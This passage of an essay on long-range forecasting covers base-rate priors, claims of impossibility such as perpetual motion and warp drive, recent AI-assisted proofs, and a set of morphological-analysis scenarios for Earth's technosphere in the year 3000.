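The table applies the formula to a room-temperature superconductor, counting years from 1911 and setting v to 1.

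| First-trial probability | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 46% | 81% | 90% |
| 1/100 | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 55% | 71% |
| 1/1,000 | 8% | 31% | 47% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the starting date matters much less than it did under Laplace's rule, because a forecaster who did not expect quick success learns less from each year of failure. Moving the date from 1911 to 1987 raises the estimate for the next century only from 19 to 23 per cent.

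All the figures in the table approach 100 per cent as the horizon grows, because the formula assumes that success is possible. For a superconductor, that assumption may be false. Suppose a forecaster in 1911 had given a 20 per cent chance that no such material can exist, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 if one can. After 115 years of failure, the chance of impossibility would have risen to 26 per cent. The chance of success would be 14 per cent within a century, 53 per cent within a thousand years, and at most 74 per cent over any horizon. Under Laplace's rule, early success is so likely that 115 years of failure would be strong evidence of impossibility. The chance of impossibility would have risen from 20 to 97 per cent, and the chance of success within a century would be only 1.5 per cent.

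The definition of a trial also matters more at long horizons. If research effort grows by a fixed percentage every year, counting years and counting 1 per cent increases in total research give similar results. Once the number of researchers stops growing, as it eventually must, each further 1 per cent takes longer than the last. Davidson compared the two definitions for AGI, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a year of work and researcher numbers that stop growing in 2100. Counting years gave a 20 per cent chance that 1,200 years of effort would fail, and counting increases in research gave 56 per cent.

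Over several centuries, then, the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's own judgements about whether the material can exist, how hard it is to find and how long people will keep looking. The 115 years of failure have comparatively little influence on an estimate for the year 3000.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method on the forum LessWrong, called the method useless because no "first trial" of building AGI ever took place, so that trial cannot have a sensible probability. Davidson's best answer is that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over time. A forecaster can instead ask how many years of work would give an even chance of success, which is a meaningful question even if it is hard to answer.

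### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Laplace's rule and Davidson's method both assume that the chance of success is the same in every trial, which Davidson lists as a weakness. This assumption can fail badly when each trial is a year, as it does for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to how the primes are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and Riemann conjectured that all of them, apart from a set mathematicians already understood, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known estimate.

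By the end of 2025, mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 166 years, so Laplace's rule gave a 1/168 chance, or 0.6 per cent, of a proof in 2026. The rate AI Impacts had found for notable conjectures gives the same figure. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Faisal (2026), in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day.

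There had been signs that the rate was changing. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a failed attempt on the hypothesis that still raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that week that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker version. By then, a forecaster who followed the news could have raised the estimate well above 0.6 per cent, whereas Laplace's rule takes into account only the number of years.

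Counting effort instead of years would have helped. If the work that people and machines did on the problem in 2026 equalled k average years of earlier work, Laplace's rule gives a chance of k/(167 + k), which is 6 per cent if k is 10 and 37 per cent if k is 100. But a forecaster in 2025 would have had to predict k and decide how many years of human work equalled a year of AI work.

The proof alone does not show that the 0.6 per cent forecast was wrong, because a solution in any particular year would have been unlikely even at a constant rate. The Riemann hypothesis is also weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail, because it was chosen after the proof as a striking example.

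A better test is a list chosen in advance, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. Six were still open at the start of 2026. AI solved two of them during the year, the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about fluid flow that Quanta Magazine describes. If each open problem had an independent 1 in 170 chance of being solved that year, the chance of two or more solutions would be about 1 in 2,000. It is much more likely that AI had raised the rate for both.

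Whether AI has also raised the rate for superconductors is less clear, because someone has to make and measure a new material, whereas a computer can check a proof. Zhang describes how a team led by Aalto University in Finland used machine learning to narrow down a huge number of combinations of elements, then calculated the properties of the most promising ones. Colleagues at Rice University made two of the materials and confirmed that they superconduct. The newspaper's editors warned that a program trained on known materials may miss a new kind of structure, which matters here because the copper oxides were such a surprise.

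With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of discovering a room-temperature superconductor within a century would rise from 19 to 42 per cent if each future year counted as three past years. Faster searching would not help if no such material exists. By contrast, the Riemann hypothesis is either true or false, so mathematicians working on it could hope for a proof or a counterexample.

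## Preposterous futures: outcomes that contradict established science

A car that runs forever without fuel is a preposterous future because established science rules it out. Nobody knows whether a room-temperature superconductor can exist, so it doesn't belong in this category. People also call things impossible on much weaker grounds, so a forecaster has to check the grounds for each claim of impossibility.

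### Grounds for calling something impossible

| Ground | What it excludes | What would have to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Dividing every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler | A proof that mathematicians have checked for nearly two centuries |
| Conservation law | A car that runs forever without fuel | A law that has held in every experiment so far |
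| Well-tested theory | A message that overtakes a beam of light in empty space | Relativity, under conditions that physicists have tested |
| Unproved conjecture | Until October 2026, certain fast computer algorithms | A widely shared guess |
| Expert disbelief | In 1903, aeroplanes | The judgement of a few people |

A proof is the strongest ground for calling an outcome preposterous, but it holds only under its assumptions. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that an unmarked ruler and compass cannot divide every angle into three equal parts. A method that ancient sources credit to Archimedes can do so because it uses a ruler with two marks.

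A well-tested theory can turn out to be incomplete, but its replacement has to reproduce the results that earlier tests confirmed. When general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915, it changed the predicted turning of Mercury's orbit by only about a hundredth of a degree per century. Future discoveries are therefore unlikely to make a scenario possible if it conflicts with a theory within the range where that theory has been tested, as would growth in energy use that boils the oceans.

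The physicist Michio Kaku, whose predictions Luu scored at 3 per cent, sorted impossible technologies into three classes in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008). According to his publisher, Penguin Random House, Class I technologies might arrive within the next century, Class II over millennia, and Class III perhaps never. According to a *Publishers Weekly* review, Class I includes force fields and telepathy, which break no known law, and Class II includes faster-than-light travel. Class III contains only perpetual motion machines and precognition, the ability to see the future.

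Kaku's classes are ordered roughly by how strong the grounds are for calling a technology impossible. Little more than disbelief counts against Class I technologies, while Class III technologies conflict with conservation laws or well-tested theories. The scheme covers only physical technologies, not proofs or conjectures. On the futures cone, Class III is preposterous, Class II is possible, and Class I mixes the plausible with the possible. The predicted arrival dates are the weak part of the scheme, because a technology that breaks no physical law, such as a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, may still never be built.

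### Perpetual motion and the puzzle of radium

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, although it burns no fuel. In an essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that a few specks of such a substance "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". Either energy was appearing from nothing or radium contained a store that nobody had known about. Physicists eventually traced the heat to the atomic nucleus, which loses a little mass when it decays and releases that mass as energy, so the heat did not violate the law of conservation of energy.

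Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report in *Nuclear Fission* that newspapers once claimed an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world at thirty miles an hour. The claim was roughly right about the amount of energy, but an ounce of radium releases it over thousands of years, at less than five watts, and the car needs about 37,000 watts.

Arthur C. Clarke imagined a scientist in 1890 being told that two lumps of uranium-235, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. The scientist would have objected that energy has to come from a known source, such as a chemical reaction, and that the lumps contained none. The scientist would have been right that energy is conserved, but nuclear energy had not yet been discovered.

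Anyone who judges a strange machine by conservation of energy assumes that the law holds and that they know every store of energy the machine could use. Only the second assumption has ever failed. A car that runs for thirty years without refuelling is not preposterous, since some submarines already run that long on one load of nuclear fuel, but a car that runs forever with no outside supply is, because any store of energy inside it must run out.

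### Warp drive

Voros uses warp drive as his example of a possible future, although relativity rules out overtaking light. *The warp drive* (Alcubierre, 1994) describes an apparent way round this rule. Space would contract in front of a bubble around the ship and expand behind it, carrying the ship along. The ship would never overtake the light beside it, but it could reach a distant star sooner than light travelling outside the bubble. Clocks on board would run at the same rate as clocks at home.

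General relativity links the shape of spacetime to the matter in it. Physicists usually start with the matter and work out the shape, but Alcubierre chose the shape and calculated what matter would produce it. Almost any smooth shape gives an answer, so the calculation does not show that the matter can exist. Here the answer was negative energy, spread through the bubble's wall. Adding up Alcubierre's formula over a thin wall gives a total, expressed as mass, of about:

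M = −(c²/G) × v²R²/(12w)

Here v is the ship's speed as a multiple of the speed of light, R is the radius of the bubble, w is the thickness of its wall, and c²/G is about 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms per metre. A bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall one metre thick, moving at the speed of light, needs a mass of about −1.1 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which in magnitude is more than half the mass of the Sun. At ten times the speed of light, it needs a hundred times as much negative mass.

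Quantum physics allows a little negative energy, which appears between two metal plates placed very close together. Alcubierre cited this phenomenon, the Casimir effect, as a reason not to give up. *Mission impossible*, a review of Kaku's book in Physics World, objects that the effect operates only at microscopic dimensions, which seems to rule out using it for spaceships.

*General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) reviews the other objections. Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford calculated that quantum theory would limit the wall's thickness to nearly the Planck scale, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. By the formula above, a thinner wall needs more negative energy, though later designs reduced the total. Other physicists found that a crew could not create or control a faster-than-light bubble on demand. Stefano Finazzi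 and colleagues found that radiation would build up exponentially at the bubble's edge and probably destroy the bubble.

Since 2020 several physicists have claimed to have designed warp drives that need only positive energy. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, described one that stays below the speed of light. They found that any warp drive is a shell of material coasting at a fixed speed, so it needs a separate engine to get moving. Erik Lentz claimed a design for a faster-than-light drive made from conventional matter.

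Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021) replied in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* that the claims of positive energy held only for particular observers. The usual test, the weak energy condition, requires every observer to measure a positive energy density. If matter at rest has energy density ρ and pressure p, an observer moving through it at a fraction u of the speed of light measures (ρ + u²p)/(1 − u²), in units where the speed of light is 1. If the matter is under a tension of twice its energy density (p = −2ρ), an observer at rest measures ρ, but one passing at 80 per cent of the speed of light measures about −0.78ρ.

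Santiago and colleagues proved that every physically reasonable warp drive within the framework of those papers fails the test. A few proposals fall outside their assumptions. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) mentions one that uses thin, infinitely large membranes, which would be impractical for a ship. Barzegar and colleagues add that some designs have more basic faults than negative energy, including incorrect definitions of total energy.

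How to classify warp drive depends on how it is described. A faster-than-light drive made of ordinary matter is preposterous because it contradicts theorems based on general relativity. A drive that uses a large supply of negative energy is possible in the narrow sense, because small amounts of negative energy exist and nobody knows whether anyone could collect more. Voros's choice is barely defensible on the second description. Alcubierre thought that a similar method could probably produce a spacetime in which travellers return to their own past.

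### A conjecture that failed in 2026

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research had produced only slightly faster ones. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Under the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no method could lower either exponent.

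Computer scientists built on the hypotheses, although nobody had proved them. They would show that a fast method for some new problem would also give a fast method for 3SUM, and infer that the new problem was hard too. These arguments, called reductions, explained why nobody had found faster methods for many problems, including a type of comparison between tree-shaped data that biologists use on RNA.

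*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying grids of numbers by leaving out operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

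The hypotheses had seemed well supported because decades of attempts to refute them had failed and dozens of other problems seemed equally hard. But reductions link those problems, so their difficulty was largely the same evidence counted many times. Researchers had also proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could not do better. Those proofs still hold, as Wantzel's does, because they do not cover the new algorithm.

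The hypotheses were false as stated, but the practical limit has barely changed. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent below n². Even ignoring its overheads, the new method would halve the work only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers or more, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A forecaster who said in 2025 that nobody would soon solve 3SUM much faster on a real computer is still right, although later algorithms may do better.

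The result does not refute a third hypothesis, that some logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables take about 2ⁿ steps to solve. But this hypothesis also rests partly on a long record of failed attempts to solve them faster, so forecasters have some reason to trust it less than they did.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

Clarke used the record of such mistakes to warn against calling things impossible. His first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. His second is that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them. His third is that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

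The argument behind the laws comes from two chapters of Clarke's book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The first, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), describes failures of nerve, in which a critic has the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. The second, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), describes failures of imagination, in which a critic does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

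Newcomb is Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve. Around the time of the Wright brothers' first flights in 1903, he called the case against practical flying machines "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact". He argued that doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. That is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine can fly if it goes about 41 per cent faster. A modern airliner carries roughly a hundred times as much weight on each square metre of wing as the Wrights' first aeroplane did.

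Newcomb claimed only that flight was impossible with known substances and forces, and allowed that a great discovery, such as a way to reverse gravity, might make it possible. On the futures cone, he placed the aeroplane among possible futures when it was already plausible.

Two critics of space travel drew wrong conclusions from their calculations. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500. The figures are right, but the fuel does not have to escape, so the comparison shows only that a rocket needs far more fuel than cargo. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would take a million tons of rocket for each pound of cargo, when the true figure was nearer one ton. He had assumed a wasteful flight path that required nearly three times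 the necessary change in speed, and by Tsiolkovsky's equation a rocket's weight rises exponentially with the total change in speed.

Clarke's examples of failures of imagination include Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus and who in 1933 called talk of atomic power "moonshine". Badash and colleagues give a fuller version, in which he said that anyone who expected to use atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Rutherford was discussing machines that fired protons at atoms, almost all of which missed. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends the remark as reasonable for such machines. In 1904 he had written that anyone who learned to control radioactive decay could obtain an enormous amount of energy from a little matter. He was therefore treating atomic power as a possible future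 rather than a preposterous one, and it remained in that category until the discovery of fission in 1938.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. Rutherford's public hope in 1916 that nobody would learn to release the energy before people could live in peace fits this argument. But he also told an old friend privately that if the process were feasible, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. In 1972 French scientists found that it had happened about two billion years ago, when a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, sustained a natural chain reaction.

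A clearer case is the French philosopher Auguste Comte's 1835 claim that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, scientists were reading it from starlight with the spectroscope. Comte had ruled this out because he could not imagine a method, although no law of nature prevented it.

### What lists of mistakes leave out

Clarke's examples show that experts sometimes err, but not how often, because he chose cases whose outcomes he already knew. If experts dismissed 1,000 proposals and 20 later worked, a writer could fill a chapter with those 20, even though the experts were right 98 per cent of the time. To test Clarke's first law, someone would have to record dismissals when scientists make them and check them later, as Tetlock did with forecasts.

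Newcomb's essay shows the problem. In it he also dismissed the idea of a balloon that floats because the air has been pumped out of it, since no known substance could withstand the pressure. That judgement has held for more than a century. A plain aluminium sphere light enough to float would buckle at about a fiftieth of atmospheric pressure. Newcomb also noted that mathematicians had shown squaring the circle to be impossible, and nobody has overturned that result either.

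The reasons behind the mistaken dismissals matter even more than their number. Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell misapplied correct physics. Vannevar Bush, who led American war research, made a poor engineering forecast when he told senators in 1945 that an accurate intercontinental missile would be impossible "for many years". The Soviet Union tested such a missile in 1957. No law of nature turned out to be false in any of these cases. Clarke himself set perpetual motion apart as a "wild-and-woolly dream", but others have been less careful. *Historical Perspective* retells Newcomb's mistake on a website about Johann Bessler, an inventor of the 1700s who claimed to have built a perpetual-motion wheel.

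An outcome that contradicts established science can still turn out to be possible. Nineteenth-century chemists treated the elements as permanent, so the alchemists' goal of turning one metal into another seemed preposterous. Radioactivity showed that some elements change on their own, and by 1919 Rutherford had changed nitrogen atoms by bombarding them. The old rule still holds for chemical reactions, where it had been tested, and none of them turns lead into gold. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold in particle accelerators, at a cost far above its value.

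Clarke also claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. Nobody can test this, since a believer can always blame a failure on people not wanting it enough. But his distinction between what we don't know how to do and what is physically impossible is useful.

### Dator's law of ridicule

In *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, Dator proposes, "somewhat jokingly", the law that "any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." Dator argues that new technologies make new behaviour possible, but people judge that behaviour by values formed around older technologies, so what later becomes normal looks obscene, stupid or impossible at first. Dator adds that the future people consider most likely is often one of the least likely.

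The law is false as a universal rule. The 1972 forecast of carbon dioxide levels in 2000 was nearly right, and its usefulness did not depend on seeming ridiculous. The law has more merit as a warning, especially about customs, because no law of nature prevents them from changing.

Readers can also easily misread Dator's law to mean that an idea's seeming ridiculous is a sign of its value. Suppose a group has 1,000 ideas about life in 2200. Of the 100 useful ideas, 90 seem ridiculous, and so do 800 of the other 900. An idea that seems ridiculous then has a 10 per cent chance of being useful, and one that seems sensible has a 9 per cent chance. The law would be nearly true but almost no help in choosing ideas. Dator accepts that some ideas deserve ridicule, and says futurists should collect evidence that makes the others plausible.

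Voros describes a more precise method in *On examining Preposterous! futures*, a post on his blog, The Voroscope. He advises looking for the unspoken assumption behind each "never" and checking whether it still holds. For the aeroplane, the assumption was a low speed. For a car that runs forever, it is conservation of energy, which still holds, so the car remains preposterous.

### How low a probability can go

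Even the best grounds leave some chance of error, so a preposterous future does not have a probability of exactly zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument against it is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A calculation usually gives only P(X given A), the chance of the event if the argument has no flaw. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assume a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of error then adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, a thousand times the report's figure. If an argument concludes that an event is impossible, P(X given A) is zero, and the event's whole probability comes from the possibility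 that the argument is flawed.

The table applies the formula to four claims. The error figures are illustrative, and only those in the first row come from Ord and colleagues.

| Event | P(X given A) | P(not A) | P(X given not A) | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster in the safety report | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Particle collider destroys the Earth | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion |
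| Someone builds a perpetual-motion car | 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| As seen in 2025, a method for comparing trees with an exponent below 3 exists | 0 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

The collider figure comes from a talk by Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made there would cause a disaster. If his argument has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability stays that low only if the odds of disaster would still be below about 10⁻³⁶ with the flaw, which nobody could know.

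In the last row, A is the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis. Reductions link comparing trees to APSP in both directions, so if the hypothesis is false, a faster method of comparing trees must exist. When the hypothesis was disproved, every barrier that depended on it fell too. By contrast, physicists might find that energy conservation fails only in some extreme condition that no engineer could use.

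Ord and colleagues split the chance of a flaw in a scientific argument into three parts: the underlying theory, the model that applies it, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since nobody then knew of radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a flawed model. Its designers ignored a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are also common. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1 to 2 per cent of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them.

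Long arguments are especially likely to contain a mistake. A study of an American collider used about 30 steps to put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is 0.3 per cent. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the study. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. In this case the correction lowered the estimate, to below one in a trillion.

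One objection is that the formula would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. The formula also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that reports should be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

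Some events really are less likely than a typical flaw in an argument. A lottery ticket can have a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a mistake in that calculation would hardly make one particular ticket a likely winner. As with alternative designs in exploratory engineering, several independent arguments are stronger together than any one alone, unless they share a flaw. The main study of black holes at the Geneva collider argued that they would evaporate, that any that did not would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

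By the conjunction rule, a claim becomes less likely as it becomes more specific. There is a small chance that physicists will one day revise conservation of energy, a smaller chance that the revision will allow a useful machine, and a still smaller chance that the machine will be a particular inventor's perpetual-motion wheel. A forecaster can therefore accept that the law might be revised without taking the wheel seriously.

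## Building scenarios for the next thousand years

A planner who has classed a tube railway as plausible still knows little about the world that would build it. That world's government, population and energy supply affect one another, so a scenario writer has to choose values for them that fit together. Planners have long done this for periods of years or decades, but very few have tried it for a thousand years. The most systematic attempt is a set of ten scenarios for the year 3000, by researchers who study how astronomers might detect technology on other planets.

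### Scenario planning at RAND and Shell

*Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) traces scenario planning to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military after the Second World War. Analysts there had tried to find the best policy by estimating the probability of each outcome. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, instead wrote out hypothetical sequences of events about nuclear war, asking how a situation might develop step by step and what each side could do at each step to prevent or divert it. Critics objected that such stories could lose touch with reality and mislead people. Kahn replied that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that even an unrealistic one can help a discussion by showing that the possibility is unrealistic.

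The oil company Shell took up the method in the 1970s. Its earlier planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. In the mid-1960s its planners looked ahead to 2000 and concluded that they could no longer count on a predictable oil market. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, later described how to build scenarios. Planners start with a specific question, list the local and worldwide factors that affect it, and rank these by importance and uncertainty.

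Some important factors are almost certain. Pierre Wack, who led much of Shell's scenario work, compared them to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which will cause a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares a few days after that. Every scenario includes these factors, and the scenarios differ in the factors that are both important and uncertain.

Many planners choose two uncertain factors, give each two extreme values, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, combines fast or gradual AI progress with development by one dominant actor or many competitors, although it has five core scenarios, each with two endings. *2050 scenarios*, from the engineering consultancy Arup, describes four plausible futures that depend on whether people put social and economic development ahead of the environment or the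 reverse.

A scenario grid with only a few factors is easy to explain, and it may be enough for a horizon of 2050, since a planner can assume that most other things will stay roughly the same. Over a thousand years, government, the economy and technology could all change. Adding factors to cover these changes quickly makes the grid unmanageable, because ten factors with two values each give 1,024 combinations.

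### Morphological analysis

General morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, makes larger grids manageable. The analyst chooses the factors, lists the values each can take, and combines them in every possible way. The analyst then identifies pairs of incompatible values and removes every combination that contains one. Judging pairs takes much less work than judging whole combinations, because one incompatible pair can eliminate dozens of combinations.

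Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu used this method to build the ten scenarios in their 2025 journal article *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. The technosphere is everything people have built, considered as one system. Astronomers who search for technology beyond Earth had mostly relied on extrapolations like Kardashev's, and the team wanted a wider range of examples. They chose three social factors and five technological ones, and kept the values of each general because today's ideologies may not exist in the year 3000.

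| Factor | Possible values | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Scarcity; abundance | Scarcity |
| Politics | Rule by one; by few; by all; by none | Rule by few |
| Society | Hierarchical; distributed | Hierarchical |
| Technology and living nature | Identical; nature inside technology; technology inside nature; partial overlap; separate | Partial overlap |
| Centres of technology in space | One; two; several; none | One (Earth) |
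| How technology develops | Unplanned; centrally designed | Unplanned |
| Most advanced role of technology | Linking people to nature; linking people to other technology; linking technologies to each other without people | Linking people to other technology |
| Smallest connected parts | Under a nanometre; a nanometre to a micrometre; larger | A nanometre to a micrometre |

The three social factors give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, which contain only 20 different pairs of values. The team scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept those that scored 2 or 3. Rule by one person failed with a distributed society, for example, which eliminated two combinations. Twelve pairs passed, but a combination survives only if all three of its pairs pass, and just three did:

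- scarcity, rule by one and a hierarchical society
- scarcity, rule by few and a hierarchical society
- abundance, rule by all and a distributed society

The five technology factors give 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations and 113 pairs. Here the team kept only the 63 pairs that scored 3. A combination passed if all ten of its pairs were among those 63, and 11 of the 360 did. The only reason the team gives for the stricter cut-off is that a smaller set would make the later work easier. The difference in cut-offs meant that the team kept moderately consistent pairs for politics but not for technology.

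Pairing the 3 remaining social options with the 11 remaining technological ones gave 33 candidate scenarios. The team gave each half of a pair a short label for its underlying outlook, such as "philosopher-king" or "technology flees Earth", and kept the 16 candidates whose two outlooks it judged compatible. Grouping similar technologies reduced these to 10 scenarios, from an initial 5,760 possible combinations.

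Anthropic's language model Claude helped with the scoring by describing each pair and giving arguments for and against its consistency. The researchers reviewed and corrected the arguments, then settled the scores. They report that Claude saved a lot of time but made some mistakes. Fluent arguments may also sway the people who read them, as detailed stories swayed Tetlock's experts. Having a second group score the same pairs without seeing the arguments could test this.

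### The ten scenarios

The team then turned each combination into a detailed world. Claude drafted a description of 300 to 500 words, and the researchers revised it and added a history leading from the present. They assigned a population to each planet or moon, considered how people there would meet needs such as food, protection and leisure, and worked out how much land they would use and what they would build. The team accepts that other researchers could develop different worlds from the same combinations. The power figures in the table are converted from the team's yearly energy totals.

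| Scenario | The world in 3000 | Population | Power use (terawatts) | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | One ruler rations scarce resources on a heavily built-up Earth | 30 billion | 60 | 0.12% |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources, with cities on the Moon and Mars | 100 billion | 250 | 0.26% |
| Golden Age | Vital resources are abundant and power is widely shared | 10 billion | 25 | Stable |
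| Living with the Land | People live by subsistence, with simple tools | 400 million | 1 | Stable |
| Transhumanism | People have redesigned living things and made Mars habitable | 40 billion | 100 | Stable |
| Sword of Damocles | Fragile nanoscale engineering keeps a crowded Earth alive | 200 billion | 600 | 0.35% |
| Restoration | After a collapse, people use simple technology to repair nature | 4 billion | 10 | Stable |
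| Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule a world that repeatedly grows and collapses | 30 billion | 60 | Oscillating |
| Deus Ex Machina | Sentient AI leaves Earth and spreads across the solar system | 200 trillion | 300,000 | 0.98% |
| Out of Eden | Opponents of technology keep Earth pristine while its supporters live in space | 30 billion | 60 | Stable |

Only Deus Ex Machina grows at close to Kardashev's 1 per cent a year, and the team concludes that rapid growth need not be part of a human future. The energy figures are weak support for this, because the researchers chose the populations themselves and multiplied each by 75 billion joules per person per year, about what the average person uses now. They assumed that gains in efficiency would cancel out new uses of energy for a thousand years, but energy use per person has risen by about two-thirds since 1965. If it rose by 0.5 per cent a year, it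 would be nearly 150 times higher after a thousand years, and the Golden Age scenario would need about 3,700 terawatts instead of 25.

### What the consistency check leaves out

All ten scenarios assume that humans have not died out. The researchers excluded extinction because they were studying how people and technology affect each other, though they acknowledge that relics of dead civilisations could be the most prominent signs of technology in the galaxy. The Millennium Project had earlier included extinction in its *Millennium 3000 Scenarios*, one of which is titled "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix". Glenn and Gordon (2012), in *2012 State of the Future*, describe how they wrote six scenarios for the next thousand years after sending an expert panel questionnaires about trends over 100, 500 and 1,000 years. The 2025 team calls its work the first systematic approach to such long-term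 scenarios of the technosphere. That is fair if "systematic" means recording the reason for every exclusion, but the team was not the first to write scenarios for the year 3000.

The team also eliminated every combination that included rule by none, which it defined as the absence or breakdown of organised global politics. For most of human history, global politics did not exist, and many people lived in small groups without rulers. A world of scarcity, distributed society and rule by none therefore has a longer precedent than any of the three combinations the team kept. The researchers may have had good reasons to think such a world could not last alongside advanced technology, but the three factors do not contradict one another, so excluding it on those grounds is a judgement about stability.

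The set also leaves out other futures that are just as easy to imagine. Abundance appears only with rule by all, so no scenario has a dictator whose robots and fusion reactors provide plenty for everyone. In the 11 surviving technology combinations, only centrally designed technology has more than one centre, and unplanned technology is always centred on Earth. This excludes a future in which competing companies, with no overall plan, build an industrial centre on Mars to rival Earth's. Nothing known about nature or society rules out either future, so both are plausible by Voros's definition.

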